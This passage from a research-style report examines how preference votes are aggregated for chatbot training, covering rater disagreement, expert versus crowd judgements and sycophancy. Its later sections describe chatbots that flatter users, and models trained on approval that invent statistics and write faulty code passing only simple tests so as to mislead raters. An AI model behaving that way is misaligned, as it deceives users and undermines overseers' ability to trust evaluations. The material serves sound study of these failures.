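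If we count only outright contradictions, students reversed their own preference in 12% of cases, and two students preferred opposite responses in 19%. So people seem to have some lasting differences in preference, but much of the conflict between two raters also appears when one rater answers twice. The change in format may itself have changed some answers. If so, students who repeated the task in the same format would agree with themselves more often, and lasting differences could explain more of the conflict between raters.

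The evidence that some comparisons are ambiguous for everyone was weaker. Only about a quarter of the comparisons that strongly divided students in one format also did so in the other. But with only two students per comparison, the two will often agree by chance on an ambiguous pair, so the true overlap could be larger.

How to treat a split vote depends on why it is split. If 30% of people reliably prefer shorter answers, the developer may want to serve both groups. If everyone wavers between two good answers, the share reflects a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on the share can be defensible. If raters waver because they keep making mistakes on a question of fact, the developer still needs the posterior probability.

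Repeated labelling doesn't show whether a consistent answer is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". In the earlier example of legal questions, the ordinary raters were right 90% of the time on ordinary pairs and 10% of the time on the fifth of pairs with an invented court case. If their errors were independent each time they labelled a pair, they would repeat 82% of their votes on both kinds of pair. A developer who inferred their accuracy from this would get 90%, but their overall accuracy is 74%. Because the raters would be equally consistent on both kinds, the developer would need someone who can look up the case to find the pairs they usually get wrong.

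## Comparisons of experts with ordinary raters

A lawyer could look up the invented court case and see that response A gives the wrong advice. But lawyers are expensive, so a developer who needs thousands of votes has to decide whether experts would disagree with ordinary raters, and be right, often enough to be worth the cost.

### Two ways to compare raters

In one design, experts and ordinary raters judge the same responses. The researcher learns how often the two groups choose differently, but not which group is right. The rate of disagreement also needs careful interpretation, because experts disagree with one another too. The groups would differ on some comparisons even if raters had been assigned to them at random.

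In the other design, the researcher scores every rater against a known answer. This measures accuracy, which a developer needs to compute the log-odds weights of the Dawid-Skene model. It works only for questions that have a known answer, which usually comes from other experts. If those experts are mistaken, the researcher will count a correct rating as an error.

*Exposing ambiguities in a relation-extraction gold standard with crowdsourcing* (2015) is an early example of the first design. Three experts had classified how a drug and a disease were related in each of 60 cases. Of 168 crowd workers who took a qualifying quiz, 32 passed and classified the same cases. Their most popular answer matched the published expert answer in 43 of the 60. The crowd's agreement score averaged 92% on the 20 cases where all three experts had agreed and 50% on the 40 where only two had. The crowd therefore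 tended to split on the cases that divided the experts, so its disagreement can help identify such cases even without a right answer.

### Experts and crowd workers in MultiPref

MultiPref allows the same kind of comparison for chatbot responses, because experts cast two of the four votes on each pair and ordinary crowd workers cast the other two. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that "expert" here means someone with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

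In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much experts and crowd workers differ. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons, which left no majority expert verdict on those. (If experts call ties as often as crowd workers, this is a kappa of a little over 0.2.) Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The two groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of these. On 9.2% of the 2,885, the experts chose one response and the crowd workers chose the other. In the remaining disagreements, one group chose a response and the other called a tie.

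We can't attribute the whole 9.2% to expertise, because some of these reversals would happen by chance. Suppose four interchangeable raters split two to two. There are six ways to choose which two prefer A, and in two of the six, both experts prefer one response and both crowd workers prefer the other. So if the groups didn't differ, we should expect a reversal on a third of two-to-two splits. Jha's reversals make up about 2.5% of the whole dataset, and chance would produce that many if 7.6% of the comparisons split two to two. This is quite possible, given that Zhang and colleagues counted 39% of MultiPref's comparisons as divided. Jha could test whether chance explains the reversals by shuffling the labels "expert" and "crowd" among the four raters of each comparison and recounting, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

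The same paper gives another reason for doubt in its analysis of MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. Jha compared the votes of the people who made the benchmark with those of experts they had recruited. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups preferred opposite responses 8.5% of the time. Two groups of knowledgeable people thus disagreed almost as often as experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref.

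The six chatbots in MultiPref also ranked in the same order whether the votes came from experts or the crowd, and each chatbot's win rate differed by less than three percentage points between the two groups. Jha warns against relying much on this result, because the gaps between neighbours are wide in a ranking of only six. Changes of the same size would move at least one chatbot with probability 0.86 in a ranking of ten, and almost certainly in a ranking of twenty.

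Jha suspects that differences between expert and crowd judgments affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual comparisons. That depends on whether the differences follow a pattern. Random reversals will largely cancel out in training, much as they do in a ranking. But if experts consistently reject a kind of error that crowd workers overlook, the reward model can learn from the experts' comparisons to reject it too.

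Jha compares MultiPref's experts and crowd workers only on their overall preference, although the raters also said separately which response was more truthful. Comparing the groups on truthfulness would help most here, because an expert and a crowd worker might choose the same response overall for its better organisation while disagreeing about whether it is true. The groups could therefore differ only slightly in overall preference but widely on truthfulness.

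Jha also asked three AI models to judge a sample of the comparisons. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. A developer who validates an AI rater against crowd votes may therefore overestimate how well it agrees with experts. Jha doesn't know what causes the difference, but some of it may come from the rule used to settle the many cases in which two members of a group disagreed.

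### Translations and summaries

Studies of machine translation provided early evidence that relying on crowd workers is risky. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators evaluate leading systems from a 2020 competition that crowd workers had already ranked. The professionals ranked the systems substantially differently and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. They also used a different procedure, marking individual errors, so their training may not explain the whole difference.

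Later work on other kinds of text also finds that crowd workers differ from specialists. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) took 20 texts from each of 14 papers and compared crowd workers' labels with those of the papers' own human coders. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and has the same scale. Crowd workers had an average alpha of 0.20 with the coders, and language models had 0.33. The models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. These figures don't show who was right, and the coders may simply have had more practice with their own papers' categories.

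The gap is much wider in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), which compared experts' and crowd workers' scores for summaries. One criterion was consistency, or faithfulness to the original text, which is close to truthfulness in a chatbot. On this criterion, the crowd's median score agreed with the experts' scores less than expected by chance (an alpha of −0.35), while the AI model Gemma 3 had an alpha of 0.65. The crowd workers also failed to separate the four criteria, and seem to have scored them all from one general impression of each summary.

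However, part of this result may come from how people used the scale. The experts gave most summaries high scores for consistency, while the crowd's scores were spread more evenly. That difference lowers alpha even if both groups would rank the summaries the same way. On fluency, the two AI judges were stricter than the experts, and their alphas were also negative (−0.38 and −0.19, compared with −0.39 for the crowd). A rater who chooses between two responses only has to put them in the right order, so the crowd workers might have done better if they had compared summaries instead of scoring them.

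### How often experts agree with one another

A developer who replaces ordinary raters with experts will still get split votes. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, physicians judged whether a chatbot's response met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Nearly all the cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.37.

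Very little of this disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in judgements and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

Missing information made a larger difference. A separate group of physicians had labelled some prompts by their kind of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and on 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. This suggests that physicians can often agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should admit it. A developer can reduce some disagreement by writing fuller prompts,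 although these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

No physician judged the same case twice, so we can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own judgments. That inconsistency could be considerable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

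In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations, which is closer to what raters of chatbots do. The tasks came from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. The graders saw the original request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, yet they agreed with one another only 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's ordinary labelers.

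The tasks are too different to show that professionals are no better than ordinary labelers. GDPval's graders also considered structure, style and appearance, on which competent people may differ. If one piece of work were always truly better and the graders erred independently, an agreement rate of 71% would mean that each was right about 82% of the time. They may have been more accurate than this about the facts if some of their disagreement was a matter of taste, or less accurate if they shared mistaken beliefs.

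Clinicians also face a mix of fact and judgement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained experts scored how far chatbots' emotional support responses soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, so even within one set of responses it depended heavily on what they were asked to judge.

| Source | What the experts judged | Agreement between experts | Agreement of an AI grader with experts |
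|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether a medical answer met a criterion | About 78% (kappa about 0.37) | About the same as between physicians |
| GDPval | Which piece of professional work was better | 71% | 66% |
| MultiPref | Which chatbot response was better, or a tie | 50% | Not comparable |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Three features of emotional support | Kappa 0.40 to 0.80 | Kappa 0.63 to 0.72, against the experts' average |

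The AI graders' figures don't show that the graders are as good as experts. In the last row, for instance, averaging two experts' judgments removes some of their individual errors, so it is easier to agree with the average than with either expert alone.

A person's expertise also varies from one question to the next. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) had computer scientists sort questions from their own discipline into those within, near and outside their expertise. In another part of the study, experts judged answers to questions they had written, so they knew exactly what a good answer required. MultiPref's graduate degrees are a much rougher guide to expertise on a particular question. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases within their specialty. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged,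 so they could easily have missed an effect.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

If experts supply the known answers, their own mistakes matter more as the raters improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with a solution. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. When the team compared AI agents' answers with these solutions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have got several problems wrong. The team went back to the physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in every one of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

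If there were five such problems, Astra's score before the corrections would have been 44 out of 50, or 88%. A developer who used that score to weight Astra's votes would have given them a log-odds weight of 2.0 instead of 3.9.

When a rater is more accurate than the answer key, we should expect most disagreements between them to be errors in the key. Suppose the key comes from an expert who is right on 90% of two-way comparisons, an AI rater is right on 98%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 11.6% of comparisons, made up of 9.8% where the expert is wrong and 1.8% where the AI rater is wrong. The expert is therefore wrong in about five out of six disagreements.

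The physicists found their errors because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If Astra had made the same mistake as a physicist, the answers would have matched and the team would have had no reason to look again. That was unlikely because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. Matching mistakes are far more common when raters only choose between two responses. A mistake that experts and AI raters share could then stay in the answer key indefinitely.

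### Two pharmacists against twenty ordinary raters

Suppose a user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. Response A cheerfully says that it is. Response B warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Of twenty ordinary raters, sixteen prefer A and four prefer B. Two pharmacists also rate the responses, and both prefer B. A's share of the votes is 16/22, or 0.73.

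A pharmacist could explain why B is right, but suppose the developer has only the votes to go on. Tests on other medical questions show that the ordinary raters have an accuracy of 0.6 and the pharmacists 0.9. With an even prior, an ordinary vote has a log-odds weight of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and a pharmacist's vote log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. One pharmacist's vote therefore cancels a margin of about 5.4 ordinary votes.

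The ordinary raters' margin for A is 12, which contributes 12 × 0.41 = 4.87. The pharmacists contribute 2 × 2.20 = 4.39 against A. The total is 0.47 in favour of A, so the probability that A is better is 0.62. The pharmacists' votes reduce this probability from over 0.99, but not to below 0.5.

This calculation assumes that all 22 people err independently. But the ordinary raters' accuracy of 0.6 could be an average over two kinds of question. On three-quarters of the questions, nothing is misleading and they are right 70% of the time. On the other quarter, they share a mistaken belief, such as that any medicine sold without a prescription is harmless, and are right only 30% of the time. In this example, the pharmacists don't share the belief and are right 90% of the time on both kinds.

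A vote of sixteen to four for A now has two plausible explanations. Either A is better and the question is straightforward, or B is better and the question is one of the misleading ones. The first is three times as likely as the second, so the ordinary votes give odds of only 3 to 1 for A, compared with 130 to 1 if they were independent. Adding more ordinary raters can't raise these odds. A single pharmacist's vote gives odds of 9 to 1, so it outweighs any number of ordinary votes.

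| Assumption about errors | Odds for A from the ordinary votes | Odds for B from the pharmacists | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone errs independently | 130 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary raters share a mistaken belief on some questions | 3 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 0.04 |
| The same, and the pharmacists always err together | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.25 |

The last row allows for shared errors among the experts too. If both pharmacists learned from the same textbook and make exactly the same mistakes, the second one's judgment adds no information. The art professionals who underpriced expensive paintings shared an error of this kind. Two experts who trained in different places therefore give more information than two equally accurate experts from the same department.

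The pharmacists' advantage also depends on their accuracy on the misleading questions. If they could only guess on those, but erred independently and kept their accuracy of 0.9 on the others, the probability that A is better would be 0.11. Their judgment would still outweigh the ordinary raters', because on a misleading question a guesser is more reliable than someone who is usually wrong.

Shared errors also affect which raters are better value. If ordinary raters made independent errors, a majority vote of about 41 of them would be right 90% of the time, as often as one pharmacist, and a developer could choose whichever was cheaper. With the shared belief, the majority would be right at most 75% of the time, however many ordinary raters the developer paid.

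### Whether expertise should count on taste and values

One objection to giving experts' votes more weight is that many comparisons have no right answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) criticises the belief that meaningful differences of opinion arise only from technical expertise or the quality of people's work. Someone who holds this belief will treat a layperson's dissenting vote as an error to remove, even though it may be a considered opinion that a developer should record.

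The objection is right about the goldfish poems. A log-odds weight is calculated from a rater's accuracy, and a poetry professor can't be accurate or inaccurate about which poem a reader should enjoy. Giving the professor five votes would just train the chatbot to write for professors. The objection also holds for public values when raters serve as authorities. We follow their decision because they represent the public, and a degree doesn't make a rater more representative.

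Expertise doesn't help with many of the judgments in ordinary preference data. In Zhang and colleagues' count, length, format and unclear prompts each caused more disagreements among MultiPref's raters than errors did. A graduate degree in chemistry doesn't help a rater decide how long an answer should be, so it isn't surprising that experts and crowd workers produced the same ranking of chatbots. But the count can't include errors that all four raters missed, which are the ones a developer most needs an expert to catch.

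The objection is weaker for questions that combine facts and values. Suppose a user asks whether a city should cap rents. Economists have evidence about how a cap would affect the supply of housing, but no special authority on whether protecting current tenants is worth making it harder for newcomers to find a home. A single vote on which response is better combines both judgments, so weighting economists more heavily gives extra weight to their politics as well as their knowledge. It would be better to ask economists which response describes the effects more accurately, and to ask a representative group which one treats the competing interests more fairly.

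The answer an expert prefers is also not always the most useful one for the person who asked. A pharmacist may prefer a technically complete explanation of how warfarin works, while a patient needs one that is easy to follow. Patients are better judges of whether the explanation is clear, though the pharmacist should decide whether it is correct.

Using expert raters should therefore change the verdict mainly when one response is better by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote and most raters lack the knowledge to recognise this. Questions about drug interactions and legal citations are good examples. Any rater with a calculator can check a product like 17 × 24, so for questions like that, giving ordinary raters more time or better tools may achieve as much as hiring a mathematician.

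A developer can also keep the same raters and try to account for what they know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's vote on a given comparison is likely to reflect what that rater values. A rater who wants correct answers but can't recognise them then has less influence on questions of fact. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models trained with existing methods. The developer still has to know which questions exceed the raters' knowledge.

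A developer with a limited budget for experts would do better to choose comparisons by subject than by how divided the ordinary raters are. For example, the developer could send every question about drug interactions to a pharmacist, including those on which the ordinary raters all agree. In the warfarin example, ordinary raters typically split 70 to 30 whether they are right or misled, so the vote share doesn't show when an expert is needed. The drug and disease study offers some support for sending experts the most divisive comparisons, since the crowd was least united where the experts also disagreed, but those are the cases where an expert's verdict is least certain.

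## Cases in which most raters favour the worse response

In the invented warfarin example, most ordinary raters preferred the dangerous answer because they shared a mistaken belief about medicines. Real raters may also favour the worse response, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with the subject, such as the response's tone or whether it agrees with the user.

When raters are right less than half the time, the majority of a larger panel is wrong more often. If each rater independently prefers the worse response 60% of the time, a majority of 101 raters will prefer it about 98% of the time. A developer who assumes that raters do better than chance will read the larger panel's wider margin of votes as stronger evidence that the worse response is better. If the same feature sways raters on many prompts, a reward model trained on their preferences will learn to reward that feature.

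### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest two reasons raters might encourage it. A rater may find agreement more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and think the agreeing response is correct.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters in Anthropic's helpfulness data favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. From these features they correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out votes. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed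 the chance that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also tended to prefer the more truthful response.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also reports a test in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compares responses that agree with responses that correct the user. Claude 2's preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured agreement, because the correction gave no explanation and the agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than agreement, but agreement still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. These were the ones Claude 2 itself considered most likely to be true, so it isn't surprising that a related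 model did badly on them.

Sharma and colleagues then showed each pair of responses, the agreeing one and the explained correction, to five crowd workers who couldn't look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The risk that raters will prefer the agreeing response is greatest where they don't know the answer themselves.

A larger test from Meta found a weak link between agreeing with the user and winning votes, and the link varied by dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade how much each response agreed with the user in three datasets of human votes. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The last column below excludes comparisons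 in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable response when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

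Agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded whether the user's claim was valid. They calculated the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. For valid factual claims, where favouring agreement is no cause for concern, this gap was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, 23.4 in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters preferred the response that agreed less slightly more often.

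Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, so a user with a mistaken moral view also judges whether the chatbot should have challenged it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that votes from the person who wrote the prompt lead to more sycophantic reward models than votes from independent raters. The Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, chatbots and instructions. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to give the same comparisons to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters.

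### Confident tone

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge, and checking a confident claim takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how this affects raters. They gave several chatbots a hidden instruction to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowd workers then marked whether each response contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a subset themselves.

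| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the responses where the researchers found the most. Each response had about four crowd ratings, which Hosking and colleagues combined by taking the most common answer. If the subset they checked was typical, the majority missed more than 90% of the errors in assertive responses, and collecting more votes of this kind wouldn't have helped.

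The researchers' percentages rest on small numbers, apparently 14 wrong responses out of 57 for the assertive instruction and 6 out of 48 for the cautious one, so the apparent rise in true errors could be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own labels may be biased.

Another group of crowd workers scored overall quality, and responses that seemed more assertive tended to score higher (correlation 0.68). Part of this correlation could be harmless, because good answers may sound more confident. The hidden instructions provide a better test. Responses from chatbots told to be assertive scored slightly higher than those from chatbots given no instruction on tone. Responses from chatbots told to be cautious scored worst, but that instruction also made the chatbots refuse 24% of requests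 instead of 3.5%, which raters had good reason to dislike.

### Length and formatting

A rater can see at a glance that an answer is long and has neat headings, but checking whether it is right may take several minutes. A long answer also seems to have taken more effort, and is more likely to include something the rater hoped to find.

Hosking and colleagues found that quality scores rose with length until responses began to repeat themselves. A longer answer may be more useful, but raters are biased when they reward length that adds nothing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which a chatbot trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, learned to write long responses of lower quality.

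There is less evidence on formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that format was a common cause of the disagreements they examined, but raters who disagree about format don't all prefer the same kind. To measure an overall preference, researchers would have to show raters the same content with and without headings and lists, and pair a well-formatted wrong answer with a plain correct one.

### Answers that training has made more convincing

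The wrong responses described so far came from chatbots that weren't trained on the approval of the raters who judged them. Such training may teach a chatbot which wrong answers raters accept. Wen and colleagues tested this with two tasks that have known answers. In QuALITY, a chatbot reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve a problem.

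For QuALITY, one chatbot trained with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For APPS, the reward was passing the two simplest tests of the program, which imitates how people check code. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer and students ten minutes per program, and both earned more for correct judgements.

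Approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points on QuALITY and by 14.3 points on APPS, while correctness barely changed. The next table shows how often a person accepted a wrong output. The last two columns show how often a majority of five would accept one, assuming that people judge independently and that all wrong outputs are equally convincing.

| Task and reward | One person, before | One person, after | Majority of five, before | Majority of five, after |
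|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 44% | 84% |
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 33% | 77% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 16% | 46% |

Before training, a panel of five would have caught more errors than one person. After training, the panel would have caught fewer errors than one person on QuALITY, because more than half of the readers accepted the typical wrong answer.

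People's comments suggest why. The trained chatbots invented statistics and quotations that sounded relevant, while the untrained ones sometimes invented nonsense. The trained chatbots also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the untrained ones might start by defending one answer and end up defending another. Some of the trained chatbots' faulty programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, all of which these programs passed. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained chatbot's programs (558 seconds against 540).

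It is less certain whether ordinary training would produce such answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect may come from bugs. According to their longer post, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, so the chatbot usually couldn't have found the answer, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. When they reran the training with this code, the chatbot gave the same letter about 98% of the time, and presumably could improve only how persuasive it sounded.

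They then supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step. This time, accuracy rose along with the reward. They tried this on only one of the three set-ups, which used Chatbot Arena votes, and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues reply that such truncation is common in training software, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

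The criticism weakens the claim that standard training makes chatbots misleading. It has less effect on the finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers even with the passage in front of them. Raters who don't have time to check the sources are likely to make similar mistakes, whatever caused the chatbot to write misleadingly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because it was too agreeable. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects, and promised to change the training and the chatbot's standing instructions.

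In a second post, OpenAI described its tests of the update before release. Automatic evaluations "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None of them flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, OpenAI also said that a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, and that the chatbot's memory feature made the problem worse.

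In the episode, aggregate approval led a company to release a model that it then judged to be worse. Such a test measures whether people like a response when they see it. Someone who enjoys being told that their anger is justified may well click thumbs-up, and may regret the advice a month later.

But we can't tell from this case how often a majority picks the worse of two responses. OpenAI's accounts don't give vote shares for particular comparisons or identify which responses were better. The A/B tests compared whole versions of the chatbot across many conversations, and the update combined several changes. A small group of users could also have missed a problem that a larger group would have noticed. The testers' doubts turned out to be justified, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such doubts are justified.

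### How optimisation enlarges a small lean

A weak preference for agreement in raters' votes can produce a strong tendency to agree in the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues use the optimal-policy formula to work out when this happens. In this formula, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales.

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let a be the probability that the chatbot agrees before training. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/τ) over the agreeing responses it might write, and M₀ the average over the correcting ones. After training,

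odds of agreeing = a/(1 − a) × M₁/M₀.

Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀.

Suppose the chatbot agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time at first, and every agreeing response beats every correction with 59% of the votes. The reward gap is log(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. With a penalty weight τ of 1, training raises the rate of agreement from 20% to 26%. With the same votes, a weight of 0.25 raises it to 52%, and a weight of 0.1 raises it to 90%. The starting rate also matters, because a chatbot that almost never agrees with false beliefs produces few agreeing responses for training to reinforce.

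The same process also amplifies a lean towards the truth. To see which lean is more common, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correcting responses had the higher average on the rest.

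They then had another chatbot write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. But the agreeing and correcting responses were written under different instructions, so they may also have differed in length or confidence. Some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for an encouraging style.

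Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing agreement with a false belief. The developer subtracts this penalty, τ log(M₁/M₀), from the reward of every agreeing response. In the example it is 0.36, which equals the raters' lean. They didn't test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, the developer also has to know which users' beliefs are false, and raters who knew that might not have favoured the agreeing responses.

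### Winning often with a lower average reward

Shapira and colleagues prove that responses that agree with the user can win most of their comparisons with corrections without having the higher average reward, even when votes fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and every correcting response has a reward of 0. Four out of five agreeing responses are mild and friendly. Each beats a correction 70% of the time, which corresponds to a reward of 0.85. The remaining fifth tell the user to take a double dose of someone else's leftover pills. These beat a correction only 1% of the time, so their reward is −4.6. Then

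share of comparisons that agreement wins = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.56, and

average reward of agreement = 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.6 = −0.24.

A few terrible responses can't lower the share of wins by much, because each can lose at most all of its comparisons. But a response's reward falls without bound as its chance of winning approaches 0, so a few terrible responses can outweigh, in the average reward, many that raters narrowly prefer.

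A developer can't predict from either number alone whether training will increase agreement. The average reward gives the right direction when training is very light. With a penalty weight of 10, the odds of agreeing in this example fall by about 0.3%, but with a weight of 1 they rise by 87%. At the lower weight, training nearly eliminates the advice about leftover pills and shifts its probability towards the friendly responses that raters like.

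A few corrections with very high rewards can have the opposite effect. Suppose all agreeing responses have a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten have a reward of 0 and the tenth has a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.3. With a penalty weight of 2, training raises the odds of agreeing by 22%. With a weight of 0.5, it cuts them by 82%, because it then strongly favours the corrections with a reward of 3.

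The friendly response earns its reward of 0.85 only because 70% of raters are wrong about antibiotics.

### Changing what raters see or are asked

Letting raters look things up is of little use if they don't have enough time to do it. Hosking and colleagues told crowd workers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors. They were paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. The answer key for QuALITY came from people with no time limit, but Wen and colleagues didn't test whether their own readers would catch more errors with more time.

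In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who went through a list of possible errors before judging overall quality gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Checking first helps only if raters find the errors. Raters' answers to separate questions also influenced one another. When the researchers showed a response written for a different prompt, raters rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although its facts hadn't changed.

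Developers can also show raters corrections that explain the user's mistake, since such explanations made a large difference to the Claude 2 preference model. A developer who wants raters to vote for the more truthful response should make both responses equally thorough.

AI raters are easier to instruct. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant promised to give them. They used the preference model to choose the best of up to 4,096 responses from a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. With the added exchange, the model selected truthful responses somewhat more often but still did much worse than a perfect judge of truthfulness. On the hardest misconceptions, the response chosen from 4,096 was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary preference model and about 25% with the perfect judge. Many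 of the failures therefore came from choosing badly, since truthful responses were often available.

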